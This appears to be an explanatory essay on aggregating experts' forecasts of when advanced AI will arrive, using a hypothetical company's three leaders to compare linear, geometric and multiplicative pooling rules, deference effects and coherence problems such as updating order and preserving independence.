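All of this concerned the risk of catastrophe by 2100, not when advanced AI would arrive. The two groups gave nearly the same probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. They disagreed mostly about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

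Near-term evidence should do more to settle an argument about 2027 or 2030, because much of it will arrive before then. The AI Futures forecasters were still up to 26 months apart in August 2026, after months of discussion. Their forecasts converged by November, mainly because of one METR estimate.

Adversarial collaborations among scientists have had somewhat better results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed one, across 13 projects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% gave answers that the study classed as "complicated". Participants usually came to understand the problem better without either side winning. The sample excludes everyone who gave up partway, so the overall results are probably worse.

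### How far forecasts of AI progress converge

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, provides evidence on forecasts of arrival dates themselves. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts alone and in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. One question was when a single AI system would pass a set of tests that included a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person.

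Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the rise. The groups still ended 14 years apart, at 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI experts.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither specialists nor generalists in the tournament had materially changed the other group's forecasts of catastrophe. The paper suggests that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would soon be scoring forecasts about the distant future. If that is right, A and C will argue more honestly about what AI will do by next June than about the 2030s.

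Where the superforecasters did come to agree, they may have been wrong. Once the tournament's near-term questions could be checked, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed its first three surveys, which drew on 339 experts. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%. Across all questions that let people express uncertainty, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation, and forecasters' own uncertainty for the other 49%.

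The company can do a similar calculation for the end of 2027. The variance of the three leaders' probabilities is 0.051. Their own uncertainty, the average of p(1 − p), is 0.166. Disagreement is therefore only about 23% of the total, and A, B and C would still be very unsure of the date if they agreed completely.

The panel also shows how slowly opinions change without formal debate. In spring 2026, participants again answered a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. This cut the gap between the groups by about half,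 probably more because of nine months of AI news than because of anyone's arguments.

The 2026 survey also asked about AGI, which it defined as beating a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Together these imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. C, the company's sceptic, gives 30% by the end of 2030 for a harder milestone, and so is much more bullish than the typical outside expert was that spring. None of the three leaders will argue for the typical expert's view, so the coordinator should present it.

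### When one forecaster defers to another

Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast shows how one person's opinion influences another's forecast. Lifland and colleagues used a simple model of how much AI speeds up coding, which assumes that the speedup factor minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2 and the factor for an Automated Coder at 20, so the factor minus one had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

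Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, "partly deferring" to Lifland and another researcher, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, who both felt that the doubling time was longer. The simple model puts the Automated Coder in November 2027 if the doubling time is 3.5 months and in May 2028 if it is five. Deferring may therefore have pushed Kokotajlo's forecast back by up to half a year, though he might have partly discounted the surveys anyway.

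Kokotajlo reasonably deferred to Lifland about the doubling time, and this may have made his forecast more accurate. But when someone else averages their forecasts, Lifland's opinion about the doubling time counts in his own forecast and again, in part, in Kokotajlo's.

Suppose B and C in the invented company learn no new facts, but each moves a third of the way toward A's forecast out of respect for A's judgment. B goes from 0.30 to 0.40, and C from 0.05 to about 0.23. The simple average rises from 0.32 to 0.41. A's original forecast now has 5/9 of the weight in the average instead of 1/3, although nobody decided to give A more weight. The range has shrunk from 55 points to 37, so an outsider would think the leaders had found new grounds for agreement.

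People also defer to peers who aren't part of the discussion. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the more likely explanation is that participants would assume their peers had seen new evidence, rather than that they wanted to fit in. Under either explanation, two leaders who defer to the same researcher give the company less than two independent opinions.

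### Recording what changed and why

The coordinator can keep deference separate by asking each leader for three numbers. The first is the private answer from before the discussion. The second takes in any new evidence and arguments but ignores what number anyone else gave. The third is what the leader believes after allowing for colleagues' opinions as well. Suppose that all three leaders turn out to have known about A's unreleased model when they first answered, so hearing about it again changes nothing. Their record for the end of 2027 would look like this:

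| Leader | First answer | After new evidence | After deferring | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Trusts A's judgment of the company's models |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 | Thinks A has forecast recent progress better |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.41 | |

The company should combine the second answers. They include everything the leaders have learned from one another but don't count A's opinion three times. If B and C are right that A is the better forecaster, the company can give A more weight openly, so that others can challenge the decision. The third answers are still worth keeping, because they are what B and C would say if a journalist asked what they really believed.

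The record should also briefly list the evidence behind each forecast and note who knew about it before the discussion. Here, all three leaders would list the unreleased model. This shared evidence matters later if the company considers extremizing, which means pushing the combined probability away from the middle to allow for evidence that the forecasters don't share.

If C can't say how much of the change in their answer came from an argument and how much from the person making it, the coordinator should ask which specific fact or argument was new. If C can't name one, the company should use C's first answer.

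## Choosing a formula for combining the forecasts

A, B and C discussed their forecasts but didn't change them, so the company now has to combine the original numbers. The three standard formulas give chances of 0.32, 0.26 and 0.15 that AI will match top experts by the end of 2027, at least a year before the company finishes protecting its model weights. The choice of formula can halve the estimate.

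### The three formulas

The linear pool is the ordinary average. For the geometric pool, the company multiplies the three probabilities for each period and takes the cube root. For the multiplicative pool, it only multiplies them. In the table, A, B and C are the leaders' probabilities for a period, and k is the number that makes the results for the three periods add up to one.

| Pool | Formula for each period | By end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | After 2030 |
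|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (A + B + C) / 3 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.367 |
| Geometric | k × ∛(A × B × C) | 0.262 | 0.391 | 0.347 |
| Multiplicative | k × A × B × C | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.350 |

For the end of 2027, the product is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.009. The products for the two later periods are 0.030 and 0.021. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.060, gives the multiplicative pool. The cube roots of the products are 0.208, 0.311 and 0.276, and dividing each by their sum, 0.795, gives the geometric pool.

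The company can also give the leaders unequal weights that add up to one. The linear pool multiplies each leader's probability by their weight, and the geometric pool raises it to the power of their weight. (The cube root is the case where each weight is one-third.) The multiplicative pool raises each probability to the power of one, so the powers add up to three instead of one, which causes most of the differences between the multiplicative and geometric pools.

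### Why the answers differ

The linear pool depends on the sums of the leaders' probabilities, and the other two pools depend on the ratios between them. A thinks the milestone is twice as likely to come by the end of 2027 as in 2028 to 2030. B thinks it is three-quarters as likely, and C one-fifth. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.3, which is also the ratio between the multiplicative pool's probabilities for the two periods, 0.15 and 0.50. The geometric pool uses the cube root of 0.3, about 0.67, so its probabilities for the two periods are closer together. The linear pool gives both periods the same probability, because the leaders' probabilities happen to add up to 0.95 for each.

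Multiplying the leaders' probabilities favors the middle period, 2028 to 2030, because no leader gives it a very low probability. The lowest is C's 0.25, while each of the other periods has at least one leader at 0.10 or below.

When the company multiplies the forecasts, one leader's near-zero probability pulls the group's probability close to zero, even if the other leaders' probabilities are much higher. Suppose C becomes even more sceptical about 2027 and moves the probability taken from that year to the period after 2030. The group's probability for the end of 2027 then changes as follows.

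| C's chance for end of 2027 | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.317 | 0.262 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 0.302 | 0.140 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |

If C gives a probability of zero, the last two figures in the bottom row will be zero even if A raises 0.60 to 0.99. An enthusiast can likewise outweigh the others' forecasts for late dates by giving those dates a very low probability. If A gave 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001 for the three periods, the multiplicative pool's chance for "after 2030" would drop from 0.35 to about 0.005, even though C still gives it 0.70.

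If at least one leader gives each period a probability of zero, all the products are zero and cannot be rescaled. Dietrich and List therefore define both formulas only for people who give every outcome some probability. A leader who writes "0" often means "too small to bother with", so the coordinator should ask for a number. The difference between 0.01 and 0.001 hardly affects an average, but it matters a lot when the forecasts are multiplied.

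Whether the veto is a fault depends on what C knows. If C has seen proof that the necessary chips can't exist before 2028, the company's forecast should drop to zero, and averaging would discard the most useful information anyone has. But if C is merely overconfident, the veto lets one person's mistake determine the company's forecast.

### Two requirements that leave only the average

The company can decide what it requires of any formula and see which ones qualify, instead of comparing results. Dietrich and List review the requirements, called axioms, that theorists have proposed.

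*Eventwise independence* requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. *Unanimity preservation* requires that if all the leaders submit the same forecast, the group adopts it. János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, showed that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools satisfy requirements like these two.

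The reason is that probabilities have to add up. The company's chance for "by the end of 2030" must equal its chance for "by the end of 2027" plus its chance for "2028 to 2030". Under eventwise independence, the company works out each of these figures separately, from the leaders' numbers for that event alone. A formula D that does this has to satisfy D(x) + D(y) = D(x + y), where x lists the leaders' probabilities for one period and y lists them for the other. Products and roots break that equation. Only a weighted sum satisfies it, and unanimity preservation makes the weights add up to one. (A full proof also has to show that D is the same for every event.)

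With only two outcomes, D just has to give probabilities for "yes" and "no" that add up to one. The geometric and multiplicative pools can do that too, since anyone's probability for "no" follows from their probability for "yes". The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer averaging when a company asks a single yes-or-no question.

With three periods, the theorem also requires each leader's weight to be the same for every event, however uneven their expertise. Suppose the company thinks A knows more about the near future and C knows more about the long term. It gives A half the weight for the first period, C half the weight for the last, and everyone equal weight in between. The combined probabilities are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.45, which add up to more than 1.15 instead of 1.

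Dietrich and List give several reasons for eventwise independence. It fits the democratic idea that a group's view on an issue should depend on its members' views on that issue. It is easy to administer, because the group can settle one event at a time. It also prevents whoever sets the questions from changing an answer by adding or removing other questions.

They find it less convincing for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", where it seems odd to ignore what people think about snow and about wind. This objection is weaker for timelines. A later paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017), separates questions about assorted events from forecasts of a single quantity, such as a share price, for which people can often supply a whole distribution. The date of a milestone is such a quantity, and asking whether the milestone will be reached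 by the end of 2030 is as natural as asking about either of the periods that range contains.

### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose all three leaders read the same new test result. They could each revise their forecasts and then pool them, or pool first and revise the pooled forecast. *External Bayesianity* requires both orders to give the same forecast. Dietrich and List point out that if the order matters, someone who controls when the leaders see the result can influence the company's forecast. The geometric pool always meets this requirement, but the linear pool generally doesn't unless one person has all the weight.

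With the geometric pool, the leaders get the same combined forecast whether they update on the test result before or after pooling. To update, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each period by L, the probability of seeing that result if the milestone comes in that period, and then rescales. If the leaders update first, the pool for each period is proportional to the cube root of (A × L) × (B × L) × (C × L). That equals ∛(A × B × C) × L, because the cube root of L³ is L. If they pool first, they start with ∛(A × B × C) and then multiply by L, which gives the same product. The proof also works for unequal weights that add up to one.

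If the three leaders each update on the same test result before the group multiplies their forecasts, the product is A × B × C × L³. The multiplicative pool doesn't take a cube root, which would reduce L³ to L, so the group counts one test result three times.

Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* nevertheless lists the multiplicative pools as externally Bayesian, because it defines the requirement only for evidence that rules out some outcomes and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. One example would be news that the milestone had not arrived by the end of 2027. With such evidence, L is always 0 or 1, so cubing it makes no difference. An impressive test result, by contrast, makes early dates more likely without ruling out late ones. Leaders who disagree about timelines mostly argue over evidence like the test result, so Dietrich and List's broader definition is the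 relevant one.

The geometric pool also preserves unanimity, but it isn't the only formula that meets both requirements. Genest, McConway and Schervish showed in 1986 that a formula can still meet both if its weights vary with the forecasts in certain systematic ways. Adding further axioms rules out every other formula, but Dietrich and List consider those axioms technical and not very compelling in themselves. The argument for the geometric pool is therefore less conclusive than the theorem about averaging.

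### Evidence that only one leader has

Now suppose that only C has read the test result. C can update privately before the leaders pool their forecasts, or share the result afterwards so that the group updates the pooled forecast. Dietrich and List call the requirement that both routes give the same pooled forecast *individualwise Bayesianity*, and prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy it.

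These pools satisfy it. If C updates first, the product is A × B × (C × L), which equals (A × B × C) × L, the result of updating after the forecasts are combined. In the geometric pool, C's evidence would multiply the result by only the cube root of L.

The other half of the proof starts from any formula that meets the requirement, and shows that it must be multiplicative:

1. Imagine that all three leaders give each period a probability of one-third. Call the group's forecast in this case P₀.
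2. Replace A's flat forecast with the one A really holds. Moving from a flat forecast to A's is the same as updating on evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to A's probabilities. By the requirement, the group's forecast changes as if the whole group had learned this evidence, so it becomes P₀ × A, rescaled.
3. Do the same for B and then for C. The group's forecast is now P₀ × A × B × C, rescaled, whatever the formula looked like at the start.

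The theorem therefore covers a family of formulas, one for each P₀. The plain product used earlier is the formula with a flat P₀. Dietrich and List need another axiom to single it out, *indifference preservation*, which requires the group to give all outcomes equal probability if every member does. They think this axiom is plausible only when the members share no background information, but three people running the same company almost certainly share some.

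When people do share background information, the calculation needs their shared *prior*, p, the forecast they would all have given before seeing any private evidence. The group's forecast for each period is then proportional to A × B × C / p². Dietrich (2010) derives this from Bayes' rule in *Bayesian Group Belief*. Each leader's probability for a period is proportional to p times the likelihood of that leader's private evidence. The group's probability should be proportional to p times all three likelihoods. Multiplying the three forecasts includes p three times, so the group divides by p² to remove the two extra factors.

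The prior can matter more than the choice between averaging and multiplying. Suppose A, B and C would all have given 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for the three periods before each saw separate evidence. Dividing the product of their forecasts by the square of this prior, then rescaling, gives a group forecast of 0.697, 0.258 and 0.045. The chance for the end of 2027 is 0.70 instead of the plain product's 0.15, and higher than even A's 0.60. A's evidence raised that chance from 0.10 to 0.60 and B's raised it to 0.30, while C's lowered it to 0.05, so the combined evidence favors an early date. The plain product assumes a prior of one-third for each period, so B's 0.30 counts slightly against an early date.

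### Three people who each say 0.9

Dietrich and List describe a panel of climate experts who all give the same event a probability of 0.9. If each expert started with a much lower probability and raised it because of separate private evidence, the group's combined probability should be above 0.9.

Suppose three experts each began with a probability of 0.5 that an event would happen, and each is now at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Each expert's evidence must then be nine times as likely if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. If their evidence is independent, all of it together is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as likely, which gives a probability of about 0.999. A linear or geometric pool would return 0.9, the same probability that one expert's evidence gives alone.

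The answer depends on where they began:

| Shared starting probability | Each expert now says | Group's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.993 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

In the last row, each expert has found evidence against the event, and the group should count all three pieces. Dietrich concludes that to combine people's private evidence, the group needs their earlier forecasts as well as their current ones. This is why unanimity preservation can be wrong when people know different things.

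The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once you know the outcome. Dietrich doesn't assume that they are independent outright, which would be implausible. If a defendant is guilty, for example, each of two jurors is more likely to notice something that points to guilt. The calculation goes wrong if the pieces of evidence are connected in any other way. If all three experts read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence, worth a factor of nine, and the group should stay at 0.9. Dietrich also derives a more complex formula for evidence that only some members share.

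### Why the leaders disagree

Dietrich and List reserve the linear pool for groups that want to represent their members' views fairly. For groups that want accuracy, they recommend the geometric pool if members interpret the same evidence differently, and a multiplicative pool if each member has private evidence beyond a common background.

The company's record of the discussion shows that all three leaders already knew about A's unreleased model, so multiplying would count that evidence three times. If they share their other evidence too, they disagree about what the same facts imply, and the geometric pool's 0.26 fits them best.

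Discussion usually moves a group towards having the same evidence, but some members can't share what they know. A board member of a safety institute may have seen classified material, or be bound by a confidentiality agreement not to reveal another company's secrets. The multiplicative pool has an advantage here because it lets the institute use such evidence without anyone disclosing it, as long as each member reports both their current forecast and their forecast from before they saw the evidence.

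The geometric pool makes a group underconfident if its members have seen different evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who are unsure how often a coin lands heads and who start with the same beliefs. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, but the geometric pool of their beliefs is what they would believe after seeing 50 in 100, so it has the right centre but too much uncertainty. With three people, it would count only a third of their evidence. The linear pool does worse, with one peak near 0.7, another near 0.3 and little probability around 0.5, the proportion of heads in their combined tosses. The multiplicative pool makes a group overconfident if its members have all seen the same tosses.

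Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart have argued that the geometric pool can combine even private evidence perfectly. It can if each person's evidence only rules out some possible sequences of tosses and they pool their probabilities for every sequence. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that other formulas do this too, including one built on the harmonic mean. They also point out that anyone who could report a probability for every sequence could more easily say which tosses they saw.

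Instead of using a formula, the company could treat "A says 0.60" as evidence and update on it like any other. Dietrich and List regard this as very natural in theory. But the company would have to know how likely A was to say 0.60 if the milestone were coming in 2029, and the same for every other combination of answers and dates. Nobody has those numbers, and agreeing on them could be harder than agreeing on the forecast.

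### Redrawing the periods

The linear pool gives the same result however the company divides the future into periods, but the other formulas may not. The next table shows the group's chance of the milestone by the end of 2030 under different divisions, with the leaders' forecasts unchanged. In the last row, each leader spreads their probability for 2028 to 2030 evenly over the three years.

| Outcomes on the form | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
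|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2030, later | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| By end of 2027, 2028 to 2030, later | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| By end of 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, later | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The plain product changes so much because it treats the listed outcomes as equally likely beforehand. Whoever designs the form can therefore change the combined forecast by choosing how to divide the outcomes. If the form lists two outcomes, the starting chance of advanced AI by the end of 2030 is one-half, so A's 0.90 and B's 0.70 both count as evidence for an early date. If it lists five, four of which fall by the end of 2030, the starting chance is four-fifths, and B's 0.70 counts as evidence against an early date.

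Stating a prior solves most of this problem. If the company gives each of the original three periods a prior of one-third and keeps those priors when it redraws the periods, the five-outcome version returns to 0.65 and the two-outcome version drops to 0.69. If its leaders can't agree on a prior, the company shouldn't use the multiplicative pool for timelines.

The geometric pool is much steadier. Splitting a period in two doesn't change its result if all the leaders divide their probability for that period in the same proportions, but does if they disagree about the proportions. The pool can therefore change a probability that all the leaders agree on, unless they agree on the whole forecast. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people agree that there is a 0.5 chance of no rain. One thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain, and the other thinks the reverse. If the form lists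 heavy and light rain separately, the geometric pool raises the chance of no rain to about 0.51.

Critics can fairly call this arbitrary. For A, B and C, it moves the 2030 figure by about two percentage points, which is small compared with their disagreement, and fixing the periods before anyone answers prevents manipulation. Organizations can also pool whole curves instead of a few periods. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) surveys the formulas for doing so and reports that none is universally accepted or best for whole curves either.

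### The case for upco

Some philosophers defend the plain product under the name *upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others". They usually discuss one person who hears another's opinion, not a committee. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) begins with a reader who gives an election candidate a 40% chance of winning and then reads a columnist who says 80%. The average is 60%, while upco gives 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 73%.

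The argument is about the order in which people hear things. After changing their estimate of one candidate's chance of winning, the reader has to adjust related opinions, such as the chance that another candidate in the same party wins. A standard way to do this, *Jeffrey conditionalization*, keeps the reader's conditional probabilities fixed. The reader gives the second candidate the same chance as before if the first wins, and the same chance as before if the first loses, but now considers the first candidate's victory more likely.

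Suppose the reader starts by giving a 30% chance that candidates A and B both win, 10% that only A does, 20% that only B does and 40% that neither does. One column gives A an 80% chance, and another gives B a 60% chance. With upco, the reader ends up giving B about a 72% chance, whichever column they read first. With averaging, they give B 59% if they read the column about A first, and 63% if they read the one about B first.

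Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always avoids this problem, provided that the rule also meets four conditions:

- Swapping the two people's probabilities makes no difference.
- Two people at 50% pool to 50%.
- If one person is at 50%, a higher probability from the other gives a higher result.
- The result has no sudden jumps.

The linear and geometric pools meet all four conditions but not the requirement about order.

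Upco also treats other people's opinions much as Bayes' rule treats evidence. According to *Updating on the evidence of others*, when the opinions are about objective chances, such as how often a coin lands heads, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg likewise consider it especially suitable for such opinions.

They don't claim that upco is always best. The condition about swapping makes sense only when the two people are equally competent and well informed, and sometimes order should matter. In one of their examples, a pundit gives a serious opinion if you ask them first, but takes offence and says something wild if you consult a rival first.

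The bigger problem for A, B and C is that a rule of this kind uses only the two probabilities and, as Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge, ignores the evidence behind them. If C already knows everything A knows, hearing A's 0.60 gives C no new facts, but under upco C would update as though it did. The argument is much stronger when a leader hears from an outside forecaster who has done separate research.

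### Accuracy arguments for averaging

Elkin and Pettigrew present two arguments that the linear pool has more to do with accuracy than Dietrich and List allow. One uses Pettigrew's theorem that if a group's forecast isn't a weighted average of its members' forecasts, there is another forecast that every member expects to be more accurate.

The multiplicative pool of A, B and C, for example, gives the middle period a probability of 0.50, although no leader gives it more than 0.40. If accuracy is measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happens, all three leaders would expect a forecast of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37 to do better than the multiplicative pool's 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. The geometric pool has the same weakness to a much smaller degree.

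This is awkward for a company that wants all its leaders to endorse the combined forecast. But as an argument about accuracy, it relies on what each leader expects before learning what the others know. Three experts at 0.9 would each expect 0.9 to be more accurate than 0.999, and each would change their mind after seeing the others' evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew recommend the argument when members must be able to accept the group's forecast as their own, which is close to Dietrich and List's idea of fair representation.

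They also argue that the average is a safer choice than the forecast of a randomly chosen member. Its squared error is always smaller than the members' average squared error, unless they all agree. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, the linear pool's squared error will be 0.467, against an average of 0.518 for the three leaders. If it doesn't, the errors will be 0.100 and 0.151. The difference is 0.051 either way, which is the variance of the three forecasts.

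No other formula guarantees this, but the company isn't planning to pick one leader's forecast at random. The average does better than the other pools if the milestone comes by the end of 2027 and worse if it doesn't. The geometric pool's squared error would be 0.545 if the milestone comes by then and 0.069 if it doesn't, and the multiplicative pool's would be 0.723 and 0.023.

Which formula gives the forecast closest to everyone's views depends on how the company measures distance. The linear pool is closest by squared differences, while the geometric pool is closest by another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities by their ratios.

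### A short guide

| Situation | Formula | Chance by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast has to represent every member fairly | Linear | 0.32 |
| Accuracy comes first, and the leaders have the same evidence but read it differently | Geometric | 0.26 |
| Accuracy comes first, and the leaders have separate evidence and a shared prior | Multiplicative, divided by the prior as above | 0.70 with a prior of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, or 0.15 with a flat one |
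| Some of the evidence overlaps | Share as much as possible, then use the geometric pool | 0.26 if nobody changes their forecast |

If the leaders have separate evidence but can't agree on a prior, the company could consider extremizing an average instead. If it suspects that a leader is slanting their forecast to get their way, the pointwise median may be safer than any of the three pools.

Before calculating anything, the company should settle on the time periods and ask the leaders to justify any probability below about 0.01. A, B and C have the same evidence, so they should use the geometric pool if they wrote down accuracy as their aim, and the linear pool if they wrote down fairness. The two pools' figures for the end of 2027 differ by less than six percentage points, so the leaders could reasonably test their security plan against both before holding another meeting about the choice.

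## Keeping the combined forecast coherent

The linear and geometric pools give A, B and C similar figures for the end of 2027, so either would do for one plan made on one day. But the company will use the forecast for months, updating it on new evidence, combining it with forecasts about other questions, reporting it for different periods and taking votes that depend on it. In each case, two reasonable calculations can give different answers, even if every leader's own numbers are consistent.

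### New evidence

Suppose that in February 2027 outside evaluators report that an AI has finished a month-long research project without help. The leaders agree that such a result had an 80% chance of appearing by February if the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, 40% if it arrives between 2028 and 2030, and 20% if it arrives later. The result therefore favours the three periods in the ratio 4:2:1.

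To update, A multiplies 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 by 4, 2 and 1, which gives 2.4, 0.6 and 0.1, and then divides each by their total, 3.1. B and C do the same with their own numbers. The company can average the three new forecasts or apply the same steps to the average it already has.

| | By end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, updated | 0.774 | 0.194 | 0.032 |
| B, updated | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 |
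| C, updated | 0.143 | 0.357 | 0.500 |
| Linear pool, update then average | 0.480 | 0.300 | 0.221 |
| Linear pool, average then update | 0.559 | 0.279 | 0.162 |
| Geometric pool, either order | 0.481 | 0.359 | 0.160 |

With the linear pool, the chance for the end of 2027 is 48% or 56%, depending on the order. A manager who wanted a bigger security budget could get the higher figure by holding the result back until the leaders had pooled their forecasts. As Dietrich and List point out, such a person may mean well and simply want to improve the group's forecast. The geometric pool gives 48% either way. (It is a coincidence that this is so close to the linear pool's lower figure.)

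The linear pool gives the same forecast whether the company averages before or after updating, provided it also updates the leaders' weights by how well each predicted the evidence. Before the result came in, A's forecast implied that its probability was (0.60 × 0.80) + (0.30 × 0.40) + (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.62. B's implied 0.46 and C's 0.28. Multiplying the equal weights by these numbers and rescaling gives weights of about 0.46 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.21 for C. The average of the three updated forecasts with these weights is 56%, the same as when the company averages first.

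A company that updates its average is therefore giving A more weight, even if no one has noticed. It is reasoning as if one of the three leaders has the right forecast and the result is evidence that it is A.

This may be more than the leaders agreed to. After three independent results of the same strength, A would have 59% of the weight, B 33% and C 8%. If the company chose the linear pool because it gives everyone an equal say, C has a good reason to object. The company could instead keep the weights equal and require the leaders always to update individually before it averages their forecasts. This stops anyone from choosing whether to update or average first, but the company's forecast will then move differently from that of a person who started with the old average and saw the same evidence.

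The order of combining and updating makes no difference if everyone considered the evidence equally likely beforehand, because then the weights don't change. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear pools and calls the propositions on which people share a probability their *common ground*. In its example, three people all give a 0.7 chance that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, but they give chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 that the country needs new policies to attract skilled immigrants. If they learn that the first claim is true, the group's probability for the second becomes about 0.67, whether they update before or after combining their forecasts.

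This doesn't help much with timelines. Leaders who agree on a result's probability given each arrival date, but disagree about the dates, will usually disagree on its overall probability, as A and C did.

### Two questions at once

The company also wants to know whether, by the end of 2027, the government will start requiring a licence to train advanced AI. A puts the chance at 0.20 and C at 0.80. Both think the law and the arrival date are independent, because the vote will depend on unrelated politics and a law would take effect too late to slow the research. B has no opinion about the law, so the company pools only A's and C's forecasts.

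Each leader thinks the two events are independent, so each leader's probability that both happen is the product of the probabilities they give the two events. "Early" means the milestone comes by the end of 2027.

| | A | C | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with a law | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Early, no law | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.245 | 0.11 |
| Not early, with a law | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
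| Not early, no law | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.255 | 0.39 |

The average gives a 0.08 chance of both early arrival and a law. But multiplying the average chance of early arrival (0.325) by the average chance of a law (0.50) gives 0.1625, about twice as much.

The linear pool has created a connection between a licensing law and early arrival that neither leader believes in. In the pooled forecast, the chance of early arrival is 16% with a law (0.08 / 0.50) and 49% without one (0.245 / 0.50). A policy adviser who saw only the pooled column might tell the board that a licensing law would cut the chance of early arrival by two-thirds.

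This happens because A expects early arrival and no law, while C expects late arrival and a law. In the averaged forecast, a law is therefore evidence for C's view, including late arrival. With two equally weighted people, the gap is a quarter of the product of their disagreements: ¼ × (0.60 − 0.05) × (0.20 − 0.80) = −0.0825. It is zero only if they agree on at least one of the questions.

Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1903, when Yule described it, according to *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013). In 1984 Carl Wagner proved that it affects every rule that meets eventwise independence, apart from degenerate ones such as always adopting one person's forecast. In *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (2009), Wagner applied such results to peers who give one another's opinions equal weight, and again found severe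 limits on preserving the independence they agree on.

The geometric pool does better here. It gives early arrival a chance of 0.22, the law a chance of 0.50, and both together a chance of 0.11, which is the product of the two. Pennock and Wellman note that geometric pooling always preserves independence between two yes-or-no questions if the company pools nothing else.

Adding a third question can spoil this. Suppose the company also asks whether it will delay its next product. If the milestone comes early and there is a law, A puts the chance of a delay at 0.9 and C at 0.1. They agree on the chance of a delay in the other three cases. The geometric pool lowers the probability of outcomes on which people disagree, so the chance of early arrival with a law falls from 0.11 to 0.07, and the chance of early arrival falls from 0.22 to 0.18. In the pooled forecast, early arrival and a law are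 no longer independent, although A and C still think they are.

No ordinary formula avoids this. In 1987 Christian Genest and Wagner studied all rules that score each outcome using only people's probabilities for that outcome and then rescale the scores. These rules include linear, geometric and multiplicative pools. They proved that with five or more outcomes, no such rule preserves every independence the group agrees on unless one person dictates the result. Two yes-or-no questions have only four possible outcomes, which is why the geometric pool could preserve independence in the first example.

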